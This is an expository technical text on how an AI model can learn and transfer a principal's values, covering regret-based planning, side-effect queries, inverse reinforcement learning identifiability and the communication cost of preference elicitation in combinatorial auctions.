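A cautious assistant might choose the plan with the best worst-case value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a principal who follows this rule should switch the assistant off at once if she knows nothing about how it will pursue its reward. In the worst case, it could destroy a huge amount of a feature the reward omits to gain a tiny amount of one the reward includes.

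Choosing the plan with the best worst-case value can be too cautious in one case and not cautious enough in another. Suppose the assistant knows that Ana's friends matter either as much as her practice or not at all. The schedule with the best worst-case value is nine hours of practice and one with friends, and its regret is 1.02 if her friends do matter. The schedule that minimises the maximum regret is 7.5 hours of practice and 2.5 with friends, and its regret is 0.29 in either case. In the experiments in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), plans that minimised maximum regret also had much lower true regret than plans with the best worst-case value.

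Both rules protect only those of the principal's values that are on the assistant's list. Wang and colleagues trained a model by scoring each answer with the lower of two reward models' scores. Judges preferred the trained model to the original 61.4 per cent of the time, compared with 66.6 per cent for a model trained with a single reward model. Neither reward model could check facts, so taking the lower score did not correct for that.

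### Asking only about the side effects of useful plans

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) combines a conservative default with selective questions. The robot sorts features of the world into those it may change, those it must not change, and those whose status is uncertain. It treats the uncertain features as forbidden to change until the user gives permission.

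Asking about every uncertain feature would be tedious, so the robot asks only about those that a useful plan would change. In one example, it has to cross a building to turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes require it to open a door, and some of these also require it to move one of two boxes. It finds the relevant features like this:

1. Find the best plan if every uncertain feature may change, and note which ones the plan changes. Here it changes only the carpet.
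2. Forbid changes to some combination of the features noted so far and find the best plan again. With the carpet forbidden, the robot moves a box and opens the door.
3. Add any new features to the list, and repeat until the robot has covered every combination.

The final list contains the carpet, the door and two boxes. The robot never needs to ask about a third box or another door, because no best plan changes them, whatever the user permits.

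If the robot can ask about only a few features, it picks the set that minimises its maximum regret. Zhang and colleagues tested this method on 1,500 random layouts with ten carpets each. It had the largest advantage over a simpler method when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions worked well.

The number of plans to check can double with each relevant feature. A conservative robot may also find that it has no permitted plan. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* presents a method for this case, in which the robot asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

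Both methods need a list of the features that the robot's actions might change, and the robot will never ask about a side effect that isn't on the list. But this list describes the world, so it can be complete even if the robot knows little about the user's values. If the robot asks whether it may leave a door open, the user can refuse because the cat would escape, even if the robot doesn't know that there is a cat.

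## Whether learned rewards carry over to new environments and actions

Even an assistant with a complete list of features may learn its principal's values in one setting and have to apply them in another. For example, it might watch Ana order parcels in a city with reliable couriers, then have to order them for her after she moves to an island.

With inverse reinforcement learning, the assistant looks for a reward function that would explain a record of what a person did, given a model of how actions lead to results. A policy copied from the person covers only situations like those in the record, whereas a reward function lets the assistant work out a new policy when actions start to have different results. This works only if the assistant has found the right reward function, and many usually fit the same behaviour.

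### Why behaviour leaves part of the reward open

A reward function that gives every outcome the same value fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Researchers often exclude such reward functions by assuming that people sometimes choose suboptimal actions, but choose worse ones less often. In the usual version of this model, the difference in value between two options, in suitable units, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of how often the person chooses each. Someone who picks express delivery twice as often as standard delivery therefore values express delivery more by ln 2, or about 0.69.

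When actions have later consequences, these frequencies reveal differences in long-run value, but not how much of that value comes at each step. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) builds on a theorem that makes this precise. For any observed policy that gives every action some chance, and any assignment of long-run values to states, exactly one reward function produces both that policy and those values. In a grid with 100 squares and four moves, the assistant has 400 rewards to find, one for each move from each square, and the person's behaviour leaves the long-run values of all 100 squares undetermined.

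*Potential shaping* accounts for this freedom. It uses a function Φ, which can assign any number to each state, to change the reward for going from state s to state s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this change never alters which policies are best. It only moves reward to earlier or later steps. Suppose Ana can walk home along the main road or take a side street to a bakery and go home from there. Her discount factor γ is 0.9, and Φ is 20 at the bakery and zero elsewhere.

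| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Work to home by the main road | 3 | 3 |
| Work to bakery by the side street | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20 |
| Bakery to home | 2 | 2 − 20 = −18 |
| Whole bakery route, γ = 0.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Whole bakery route, γ = 0.95 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Both reward functions explain why Ana goes by the bakery. But if she becomes slightly more patient, raising γ to 0.95, the main road scores higher under the shaped reward, even though she would still prefer the bakery.

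A change in the streets can also cause a mistake if the assistant has assigned rewards to actions. Suppose the bakery closes and the side street now leads straight home. Ana values walking along it at 2 and along the main road at 3, but the assistant has recorded a reward of 20 for turning into the side street.

A person's behaviour may also not show how much they value each possible result of an action. *Redistribution over next states* changes the rewards for individual results while keeping each action's average reward the same. Suppose express parcels are late 10 per cent of the time. If Ana values an on-time parcel at 1 and a late one at −2, express delivery is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 on average. It is also worth 0.7 if she values both at 0.7, so she would make the same choices. But if half of all parcels were late, express delivery would be worth −0.5 in the first case and still 0.7 in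 the second.

### The parcel that was never late

The most extreme case is an outcome that never happens. Suppose express delivery was always on time in the city where the assistant watched Ana. An on-time express parcel is worth 1 to her and standard delivery is worth 0.5, so she always chose express. The assistant can't learn from her choices how bad a late parcel would be for her, because no parcel was late.

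On the island, express parcels are late 30 per cent of the time.

| Value of a late parcel | Express in the city | Express on the island | Standard | Best on the island |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Express |
| −10 | 1 | 0.7 − 3 = −2.3 | 0.5 | Standard |

An assistant that wrongly assumes lateness doesn't matter will keep choosing express, with a regret of 2.8 per parcel. Watching Ana in the city for more years wouldn't have prevented this.

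### No general guarantee from one environment

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that this problem is general. Suppose the assistant puts no limits on what the reward function might be, and allows it to depend on an action's result as well as the action itself. If the new dynamics differ from the old ones in any way, two reward functions can explain the person's behaviour equally well and still have different best policies in the new environment. The paper proves the same for a change in the discount factor, provided that actions affect what happens next. The results cover the three most common models of how people act on their rewards, including perfect optimality.

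The paper illustrates the first theorem with a slippery grid. Someone who aims right lands one square to the right, or diagonally up-right or down-right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. With invented numbers, two possible reward functions are:

| Actual movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
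| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |

Under both rewards, aiming right earns 1 on average, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, and aiming left earns −1. The two rewards therefore can't be distinguished from any behaviour on the slippery floor. Once the floor is dry and people land where they aim, the better choice is right under the first reward and left under the second.

The theorems hold even for tiny changes in the dynamics, because the rewards for individual outcomes can be enormous as long as they cancel out on average. They are therefore worst-case results, showing that the evidence can't rule out a badly wrong reward function, but an assistant that prefers simple explanations may rarely choose one. The paper also notes that redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the state and the action. This restriction helps only if the person's true reward has that form. Ana's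 does not if she cares whether a parcel arrives on time and the model treats lateness as an outcome of sending it.

The assistant must also be right about the conditions the person was acting under. By the same reasoning, even a small mistake about her discount factor can lead it to infer a reward function whose best policies are wrong. Most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but a large body of behavioural research suggests they don't.

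### Rewards for states alone

An early attempt to learn rewards that carry over used a stricter limit, allowing the learned reward to depend only on the current state. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) called a reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics considered. They proved that if the true reward also depends only on the current state, a learned reward that meets this limit and explains the behaviour is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

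The proof requires that chains of links connect all states in the training environment, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. In Ana's city nothing leads to a late parcel, so the condition fails even if the model includes lateness as a state.

Their method trains one network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and trains the learner to make the two indistinguishable. The network's score combines a reward that depends only on the state with a separate shaping term. The shaping term can account for the ambiguity, and the researchers discard that term when they move the reward to a new environment.

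Fu and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations of a simulated four-legged "ant" running, then shrank and disabled two of the ant's legs. Retrained with the learned reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130. A copy of the original running policy failed to move forwards and scored −59. Training with the true reward gave a score of 316, so the learned reward carried over only in part.

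Later researchers had trouble getting good transfer from this method. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the failures mainly to unstable training. They replace the condition on linked states with a simpler one, which they show very probably holds in large environments with random dynamics. It is less likely to hold in real environments, because the random ones let almost any state lead to any other.

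### Watching a person in two environments

An assistant can also reduce the ambiguity by watching the person in more than one setting. The two rewards for Ana's walk home lead to the same route when γ is 0.9 but to different routes when it is 0.95, so seeing which way she goes in both cases would rule one of them out.

Rolland and colleagues worked out exactly when two settings are enough. They consider two experts with the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors, though one person whose surroundings change would do as well. Each setting leaves one unknown number for each state. Because the reward must be the same in both, each combination of state and action gives an equation linking the unknowns. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S||A| equations and 2|S| unknowns. One unknown always remains, because adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. The assistant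 can recover everything else if and only if the matrix M of these equations satisfies

rank(M) = 2|S| − 1

The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent equations it contains. For a grid with 100 squares, the assistant needs a rank of 199. Rolland and colleagues found that this requirement was met when moves went astray 40 per cent of the time in one version of the grid and 20 per cent in the other. All 100 of their randomly generated environments also met the rank requirement.

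The condition can never hold if some part of the world changes independently of everything people do. Suppose nobody in Ana's office can adjust the temperature. The assistant may never learn from her behaviour how warm she likes it, no matter how many offices it watches her in. This matters only once the assistant can control the thermostat.

Rolland and colleagues therefore also found the condition for transfer to one particular new environment, which is easier to meet. Every reward that fits the first two experts leads to a best policy in the new environment exactly when watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a grid with changing wind, no number of experts could identify the whole reward, but four experts who had faced different wind patterns were enough to find the best policy for any other pattern.

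### When the environments are too similar

These results assume that the assistant knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each state. With a finite record, it has only estimates. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the rank condition is then not enough.

Their example has one good state and one bad state. In the first environment, the person ends up in the bad state three times in four whatever they do. In the second, their actions have only a very slight effect on which state they end up in. The rank condition holds, but a reward function that swaps the good and bad states explains the behaviour almost as well as the true one. If the assistant uses the swapped reward in an environment where actions do determine the state, it loses about 4.8 in total value, where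 each step in the good state is worth 1.

Finding a point from two lines that cross at a very small angle is similarly unreliable, because a small error in either line moves the crossing a long way. Each environment leaves some directions in the space of rewards undetermined, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the angle θ between the undetermined directions of the two environments, setting aside the constant they always share. If the learned reward explains both experts' behaviour with an error of at most e, the loss in any new environment with the same states and actions is at most

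e / (C sin²(θ/2))

where C depends on the problem. If the angle falls from 60 to 6 degrees and C stays the same, the bound becomes about 91 times larger. C can also be extremely small for long plans, so the guarantee may require far more data than anyone could collect.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that a reward learned from one expert carries over approximately to environments similar enough to the original. Their result doesn't contradict the negative theorems, which apply however small the change in environment is, because it covers only rewards that are limited in size and don't depend directly on the next state.

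The delivery example shows why a limit on size helps. Suppose the assistant knows that a late parcel is worth between −10 and 0 to Ana. If express parcels are late with probability p, the worst possible value of express delivery is 1 − p − 10p. This is above 0.5 if fewer than about 4.5 per cent are late, so the assistant can keep choosing express without knowing exactly how bad lateness is for her. If lateness could be arbitrarily bad, the assistant could not ignore any change in reliability, however small.

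### Choosing where to watch

If different environments reveal different things about a person's values, an assistant may be able to learn faster by choosing which environments to observe the person in. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily change an object's weight or friction, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

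They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment, they calculate how much the best policy changes when the weights shift slightly in each direction. If the policy doesn't change, no number of demonstrations there can reveal anything about that direction. The remaining directions make up the environment's *identifiable subspace*. Combining these subspaces across all available environments gives everything the assistant can learn. In Ana's city, the direction for the lateness penalty is missing, but a single district with unreliable couriers would add it.

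The method works like this:

1. Watch the expert in each available environment in turn until the estimate of the weights is reliable.
2. For each environment, calculate the *information gain*, which is high if its best policy depends on directions about which the record so far contains little information.
3. Ask for demonstrations in the environment with the highest gain.
4. Estimate the weights again and return to step 2.

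The information gain also limits how badly the learned reward can perform. If little remains to be learned from an environment, remaining errors in the weights have little effect on the best policy there. Villin and colleagues proved that after n rounds, the largest loss in any available environment is of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of environments affects only how long the first step takes. When the dynamics involve no chance, the bound grows with the square of the number of dimensions in the combined subspace, so an assistant with twice as many dimensions to learn needs about four times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee.

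For an environment outside the available set, the bound has an extra term for directions that affect the best policy there but that no available environment reveals. More demonstrations in the available environments can't reduce this term.

The researchers tested the method on small simulated environments with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations in ten training environments, they measured the largest loss across 1,000 new ones. The training environments all differed from each other by similar amounts in some tests and by uneven amounts in others. The table gives the loss multiplied by 100.

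| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Information gain after trying each environment | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour copied in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

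Learning a reward in a single environment worked worse than copying the expert's behaviour there. Learned rewards carried over better than policies only when the demonstrations came from several environments. This advantage over policies is the usual argument for inverse reinforcement learning.

Choosing by information gain helped most when the differences were uneven, because many demonstrations would otherwise have repeated what earlier ones had shown. In a test with 100 mazes, it needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as going through the mazes in turn did with 100. That result came from the version that skips the first step. The theorems don't cover that version, and the full method took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with it.

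The method often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls blocked every goal, the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the reachable squares were equally valuable. An assistant can therefore learn something from a person who has no good options, if it knows what her options were.

The experts in these tests were simulated and followed the assumed model of behaviour exactly. Villin and colleagues proved that their guarantees still hold when an expert departs from this model, with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour. They didn't test how large that error would be for people.

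### New actions with familiar features

These theorems all keep the set of actions fixed and change what the actions do. This covers some changes that feel like new actions to a user, such as giving old buttons new functions. In one of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's tests, two experts moved around a grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. The researchers then removed the wind and changed which direction each command moved the agent. The learned reward worked better after this change when the experts had faced stronger winds, which made their environments more different.

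A table of rewards for each state and action has no entry for a completely new action. An assistant that has learned weights on features can score the new action if it knows the action's features, but it must have learned the weights well enough to compare that action with others.

Suppose Ana has always chosen between standard and express delivery, which differ in speed and price. A same-day courier then becomes available. The last two columns show two sets of weights she might have.

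| Option | Speed | Price | Value with weights 1 and −1 | Value with weights 0.6 and −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Express | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same-day courier (new) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.2 |

Her past choices show only the difference between express and standard delivery, which is 1 with either set of weights, so the assistant can't tell whether she would want the courier, even though it knows both features and has seen her trade one for the other many times. If the price of express delivery had once doubled while its speed stayed the same, the difference would have fallen to 0 with the first weights and 0.8 with the second. The assistant could then have determined both weights from how often she chose express at each price.

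Knowing in advance which features a reward depends on can make much more of it learnable. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. When they placed no limits on the reward function, observing the firm under two levels of uncertainty left much of the reward undetermined. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, existing capital and investment, the same observations determined all three weights exactly. An assistant that knew these weights could assess a new kind of investment, as long as that investment affected the firm only through those three features.

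### New actions with unfamiliar features

Suppose a company offers to deliver Ana's parcels by drone. The drone is always on time but films her neighbours' gardens on the way. None of her earlier choices affected anyone's privacy, so they provide no evidence of how much she cares about it.

If the assistant's list of features includes privacy, the assistant can work out that Ana's weight on privacy is missing. The closest existing result is the extra term in Villin and colleagues' bound, though it concerns new dynamics. This term grows with the square of the largest weight the person might have and with how strongly the best policy depends on the missing direction. More records of Ana choosing between couriers would not reduce it. The assistant has to ask her about filming or see her make a choice that affects someone's privacy.

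If privacy isn't on the list, the assistant treats the drone as an express service that is never late. It has no reason to ask, just as it had none when the restaurant began donating to a campaign.

### What today's model guarantees tomorrow

A value model that is sufficient for one task is also sufficient for a new task if the assistant has already learned every direction on which the best choice in the new task depends. The new options and their results determine these directions, just as they determine the decision-relevant subspace for a single choice. An assistant that can predict those results and knows all the relevant features can check whether its model is sufficient before it acts, without new evidence from its principal. Rolland and colleagues' condition for transfer to a new environment is such a test.

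*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that when the new environment is known in advance, it helps to take it into account while learning from the old one. According to Villin and colleagues, the paper's guarantees require the original data to cover the situations that will arise in the new environment. The assistant's records from Ana's city contain no late parcels, so they don't meet this requirement.

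An assistant needs a much more complete model to guarantee the best policy under all new dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite their earlier proof that, for exact transfer to every environment in even a small range around the original, the assistant must know the whole reward function up to a constant. That is a full model of the person's values, but only for the states and actions in question.

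The assistant needs to learn much less for one known move, even a large one. Express delivery on the island is worth 0.7 plus 0.3 times the value of a late parcel, and standard delivery is worth 0.5. The assistant only has to find out whether Ana values a late parcel at more or less than about −0.67, which it can do with one question before she orders anything.

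## How much communication finding the best option takes

Naming one option out of N takes at most log₂ N bits. Finding the best one can take far more when the assistant knows what is possible and the principal knows what she wants. The gap is widest when options are combinations whose parts affect each other's value. Economists and computer scientists have measured this gap in auctions.

### Auctions for bundles

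A *combinatorial auction* sells several items at once and lets each bidder bid on any bundle of them. Governments use such auctions to sell radio spectrum. A phone company may value a licence for one region more if it also holds one for the neighbouring region, while a second licence for the same region may add little. With m items there are 2^m − 1 non-empty bundles. If a bidder's values follow no pattern, describing them fully takes one number per bundle, which is over a billion numbers for 30 items.

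Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, give a small example with two items:

| | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Bidder 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

Both bidders value the pair at more than the sum of its parts. The *efficient* allocation, which has the highest total value, gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, for a total of 10.

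Prices can prove that this allocation is efficient. Suppose A costs 3.5 and B costs 5. Bidder 1 gains 0.5 by buying A and can't do better with B, both or neither. Bidder 2 gains 1 by buying B and can't do better either. The seller collects 8.5, the most these prices allow, so no other allocation can give the three of them more than 0.5 + 1 + 8.5 = 10 in total. Each bidder can check their own part of this proof without knowing the other's values. Prices that work this way are called *supporting prices*.

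One price per item isn't always enough to support the best allocation. Suppose bidder 1 values the pair at 3 and a single item at nothing, while bidder 2 values either item, or both, at 2. The best allocation gives bidder 1 both items. Bidder 2 would want any item priced below 2, so each must cost at least 2, but bidder 1 won't pay 4 for the pair. Supporting prices still exist if they can differ by bundle and by bidder. For example, bidder 1's price could be 2.5 for the pair and zero for a single item, while bidder 2's price could be 2 for either item or both.

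Nisan and Segal (2006) proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that any procedure that finds an efficient allocation must also reveal supporting prices. Once the bidders have settled on an allocation, the prices are the most that each bidder could gain by switching to each alternative, given what that bidder has said. If these possible gains added up to more than zero for some alternative, the bidders' answers would be consistent with values that made that alternative better, and they would have stopped too early to be sure their allocation was efficient.

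### Why the conversation can be so long

*Communication complexity*, a field that the computer scientist Andrew Yao pioneered, studies how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem when each knows only part of it. They agree in advance on a *protocol*, a set of rules for who speaks and what they say. Each message can depend only on what the speaker knows and on the earlier messages. Researchers measure a protocol by the number of bits exchanged in the worst case and don't count how much thinking each person does.

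Most proofs in the field use a simple fact about protocols. Suppose two different situations lead to the same conversation. If one person is in the first situation and the other is in the second, they will still have that conversation, because neither hears anything that would change what they say.

To apply this to auctions, we can pair bidder 1 with an opponent whose values make every allocation equally good. The opponent values each bundle at the amount bidder 1 would lose by having every item except that bundle, rather than having them all. If bidder 1 has the values in the table, the opponent values A at 5, B at 4 and both at 8, so every way of dividing the items is worth 8 in total.

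Now suppose bidder 1 values A at 5 instead of 4. The matching opponent values B at 3 instead of 4, and all allocations tie again. If both pairs had the same conversation, they would choose the same allocation, and so would the two mixed pairs. But when the new bidder 1 meets the old opponent, giving A to bidder 1 and B to the opponent is worth 9, and every other allocation is worth 8. When the old bidder 1 meets the new opponent, that allocation is worth only 7, so no allocation is best in both cases.

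Every possible set of values for bidder 1 therefore needs its own sequence of messages. Nisan and Segal conclude that an efficient protocol must convey at least as much information as a full description of one bidder's values, which takes 2^m − 1 numbers.

Accepting a worse allocation may not reduce the communication to a practical amount. With two bidders, selling everything as one lot to the higher bidder always achieves at least half of the highest possible total. Nisan and Segal proved that guaranteeing any more than half can take a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of items, even if every bundle is worth either 0 or 1 to each bidder. For 40 items, the bidders would have to send at least 16 gigabytes, which would take a typist 164 years.

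### One assistant and one principal

The same difficulty can arise with only one person's values. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to plan a holiday that involves m yes-or-no choices, such as whether to fly and whether to invite her mother. There are N = 2^m possible plans. The assistant knows which plans are feasible, given prices and dates, and Ana knows which she would accept. A plan she would accept is worth 1 to her, and any other is worth 0.

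Call the feasible set F and the acceptable set G. The assistant has to find a plan that is in both, or report that there isn't one. Either result settles whether F and G overlap, which is a standard problem called *set disjointness*. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, gives a short proof that it takes at least N bits. For the holiday, the proof goes like this:

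1. Take any set S of plans. Suppose that exactly the plans in S are feasible and that Ana would accept exactly the plans outside S. No plan suits both, so the correct answer is "none".
2. There are 2^N possible choices of S, and each gives a case of this kind.
3. Suppose two different sets, S and T, led to the same conversation. It would also take place if the plans in S were feasible and Ana accepted those outside T, and if the plans in T were feasible and she accepted those outside S.
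4. Since S and T differ, one contains a plan that the other lacks. In at least one of the mixed cases, that plan is both feasible and acceptable, so "none" is wrong.
5. The protocol therefore needs a different conversation for each of the 2^N cases, and some of these conversations must be at least N bits long.

Ana could solve the problem in about N bits by saying yes or no to each possible plan, so the bound is nearly exact.

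If Ana's values are additive, with one weight for each choice, she can state her weights and the assistant can work out the best feasible plan. The table compares the two cases, using 8 bits for each weight.

| Yes-or-no choices | Bits to name a plan | Bits to find one, worst case | Bits to state additive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 80 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 160 |
| 40 | 40 | 1.1 trillion | 320 |

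At the typing speed that Nisan and Segal assume, Ana would need about 11 hours to type a million bits and about 1,300 years to type 1.1 trillion.

Knowing in advance that a suitable plan exists would hardly help. If some method could then find the plan with little communication, the assistant could run the same method without knowing whether a plan exists, stop if it exceeded its usual length, and check whether any plan it produced was feasible and acceptable. The check takes only about 22 bits, so this would solve set disjointness with little communication. Allowing occasional errors doesn't help much either. Roughgarden reports that a randomized protocol that may be wrong a third of the time still needs a number of bits proportional to N.

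A more intelligent assistant could not get below the bound by thinking harder, because the bound already allows unlimited computation. Prior knowledge about Ana can help, because the proof assumes that she might accept any set of plans, even one with no pattern.

Many cases fall between additive values and values with no pattern. If the value of Ana's holiday also depends on pairs of choices, such as staying by the sea with her mother, she has 190 more numbers to state for 20 choices, for a total of 1,680 bits. Adding every group of three raises the total to 10,800 bits. Both are a lot to ask of a person, but far less than a million.

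### Where the comparison with auctions holds

In the holiday problem, the assistant takes the place of the second bidder, and its private information is the list of feasible plans. Finding the best plan takes a lot of communication only if that list is long and Ana doesn't know it. If she knew it, she could pick a plan and name it in 20 bits. If only 50 plans were feasible, the assistant could send her all of them in 1,000 bits.

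In a chapter on the same subject, Segal describes supporting prices more generally as budget sets. Each person receives a set of alternatives and checks that the proposal is the best one in it for them. An assistant could likewise show Ana a set that contains every feasible plan and ask whether its proposal is the best. If "anything under £2,000 in June" describes such a set, she can answer easily. The set may include impossible plans, as long as she doesn't prefer any of them to the proposal.

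Bidders may lie to get a better price, whereas Ana has no reason to mislead an assistant that shares her goal. The lower bounds still apply to her assistant, because they hold even if every bidder is honest. Lying makes auctions harder still, but an assistant with one principal can ignore that problem. According to Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang (2025), in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders*, honest bidders with general values can get within a factor of about √m of the best total using a manageable amount of communication, where m is the number of items. The best known deterministic auctions that give bidders no reason to lie get only within a factor of about m. For 100 items, these factors are roughly 10 and 100.

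The comparison's main weakness is that it relies on the worst case. Suppose each plan has an even chance of being feasible and, independently, an even chance of being acceptable. Ana will then accept about half of the feasible plans, so the assistant will need two proposals on average, or about 42 bits. Roughgarden notes that on the order of √N log N bits are enough whenever the sets of feasible and acceptable plans are independent. For 20 choices, this is about 20,000 bits, ignoring a constant factor.

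The hard cases are unusual. In the standard example, each set contains a quarter of the plans, yet the sets share at most one plan, which could not plausibly happen by chance. Something similar could happen if Ana could almost never afford the holidays she would enjoy, but a conflict with such a simple cause would also be simple to describe.

Shared knowledge of a pattern can greatly reduce the communication needed. Roughgarden gives the example of a network that two people both know. One holds a group of points that are all linked to each other, and the other holds a group with no links between them. The groups share at most one point, and the two people have to find out whether they do. If the first person names a point in their group that has few links, the common point must be that point or one of its neighbours, which rules out at least half the network. If the second person names a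 point in their group that has many links, the common point must be that point or one that isn't linked to it. Repeating these steps takes on the order of (log N)² bits for a network of N points. With a million points, that is about 400 bits, again ignoring a constant.

### Kinds of value that are cheap to communicate

Nisan and Segal compare their result to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting system satisfies a few reasonable conditions for every possible set of preferences. Arrow's theorem led researchers to ask which systems work well for particular kinds of preference, and Nisan and Segal wanted auction designers to do the same. The next table shows the share of the best possible total value that bidders can guarantee if communication grows no faster than a power of the number of items and bidders. Most of the figures come from the summary by Qiu and colleagues.

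| Kind of value | Meaning | Share they can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | A bundle is worth the sum of its items | As close to 100% as they like |
| Substitutes | A higher price for one item never reduces demand for another | As close to 100% as they like |
| Submodular | An item adds less to a larger bundle | At least 63%, at most 82% |
| Subadditive | Two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of the two | 50% |
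| General | More items are never worse | About 1/√m |

Nisan and Segal proved that finding the exact best allocation still takes exponential communication when the only restriction on values is that they have diminishing returns (submodularity).

When the items are identical, finding a nearly optimal division takes much less communication than finding the best one. Suppose two bidders are dividing 1,000 identical items and each values the whole lot at 1. An exact solution can require 1,000 numbers, because each extra item might add a different amount of value. To get within 10 per cent of the best total, the bidders need only report how many items it takes to reach each tenth of the value, which takes at most 200 bits for both bidders combined.

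Simple preferences can also make complicated ones harder to satisfy. Qiu and colleagues studied auctions that include *succinct* bidders, who can describe their values completely in a short message. An auction with only succinct bidders is easy because they can all state their values. But when enough of them join an auction with many subadditive bidders, a short conversation can guarantee only a third of the best possible total value, down from a half.

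This can happen when the items form a grid and each succinct bidder wants one complete column. Each complicated bidder wants items only from their own row, so these bidders never compete with one another, but only certain small sets of columns will satisfy each of them. To leave most columns whole for the succinct bidders, the auctioneer must find one small set of columns that satisfies all the complicated bidders. Searching for this common set runs into the same difficulty as set disjointness. An assistant could face a similar problem when it has to fit a person's complicated preferences around several simple commitments to other people.

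### Asking only what could matter

An auctioneer can find the best allocation without asking for every value. Hudson and Sandholm's program keeps an upper and a lower limit on each bidder's value for each bundle. They assume that extra items never make a bundle worse, so the value of a large bundle is an upper limit on the value of every smaller bundle inside it. After each answer, the program discards any allocation that can't beat another one.

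In the two-item example, suppose the program has learned that the pair is worth 8 to bidder 1 and 9 to bidder 2, that A is worth 4 to bidder 1, and that B is worth 6 to bidder 2. Giving A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2 is therefore worth 10, and the only allocation that might beat it is the reverse. If the program then learns that A is worth 1 to bidder 2, the reverse can be worth at most 1 + 8 = 9, because B alone is worth no more to bidder 1 than the pair. The program therefore doesn't need to learn exactly what B is worth to bidder 1.

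The program avoided a much larger share of the possible questions as the number of items grew. Two bidders with 10 items have 2,046 values between them. The program needed an average of 361 questions when it asked at random about bundles that a bidder might still receive, but nearly all 2,046 when it asked at random about any bundle.

Hudson and Sandholm also let the program ask which of two bundles a bidder preferred, assuming this took a tenth as much effort to answer as stating a value. This reduced the average effort from 361 to 324. Comparisons alone can't settle an auction, because they don't show whether one bidder wants an item more than another does. They could be more useful to an assistant with one principal, because it only has to find the plan she ranks highest.

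The bidders in these tests were simulated, with randomly generated values, and each average came from only ten auctions. The savings don't remove the exponential growth. With 20 items, two bidders have about 2.1 million values between them, so asking about even 1 per cent of them would take about 21,000 questions.

Lahaie and Parkes (2004), in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, adapted query learning, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns an unknown function by asking about it, to auctions. The auctioneer guesses a bidder's values, offers prices based on the guess, and asks which bundle the bidder would buy. If the answer doesn't fit the guess, it shows where the guess is wrong. The number of questions grows with the length of the shortest description of the bidder's values in a chosen language, so the auctioneer needs few questions to learn the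 values of a bidder who cares about five particular bundles, even if there are a million others.

The best option can be easy to find even when a person's values are hard to learn. In *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (2004), Blum, Jackson and colleagues proved this for some auctions. Suppose two bidders are sharing 20 items, and each is happy with any 10 of them except one particular set of 10. Identifying a bidder's bad set could take over 180,000 questions. But each bidder's bad set rules out only one way of dividing the items into two sets of 10, so at least one of any three divisions will please both. The auctioneer can find it by asking both bidders about each of the three, which takes at most six questions, and may never learn what either bidder dislikes.

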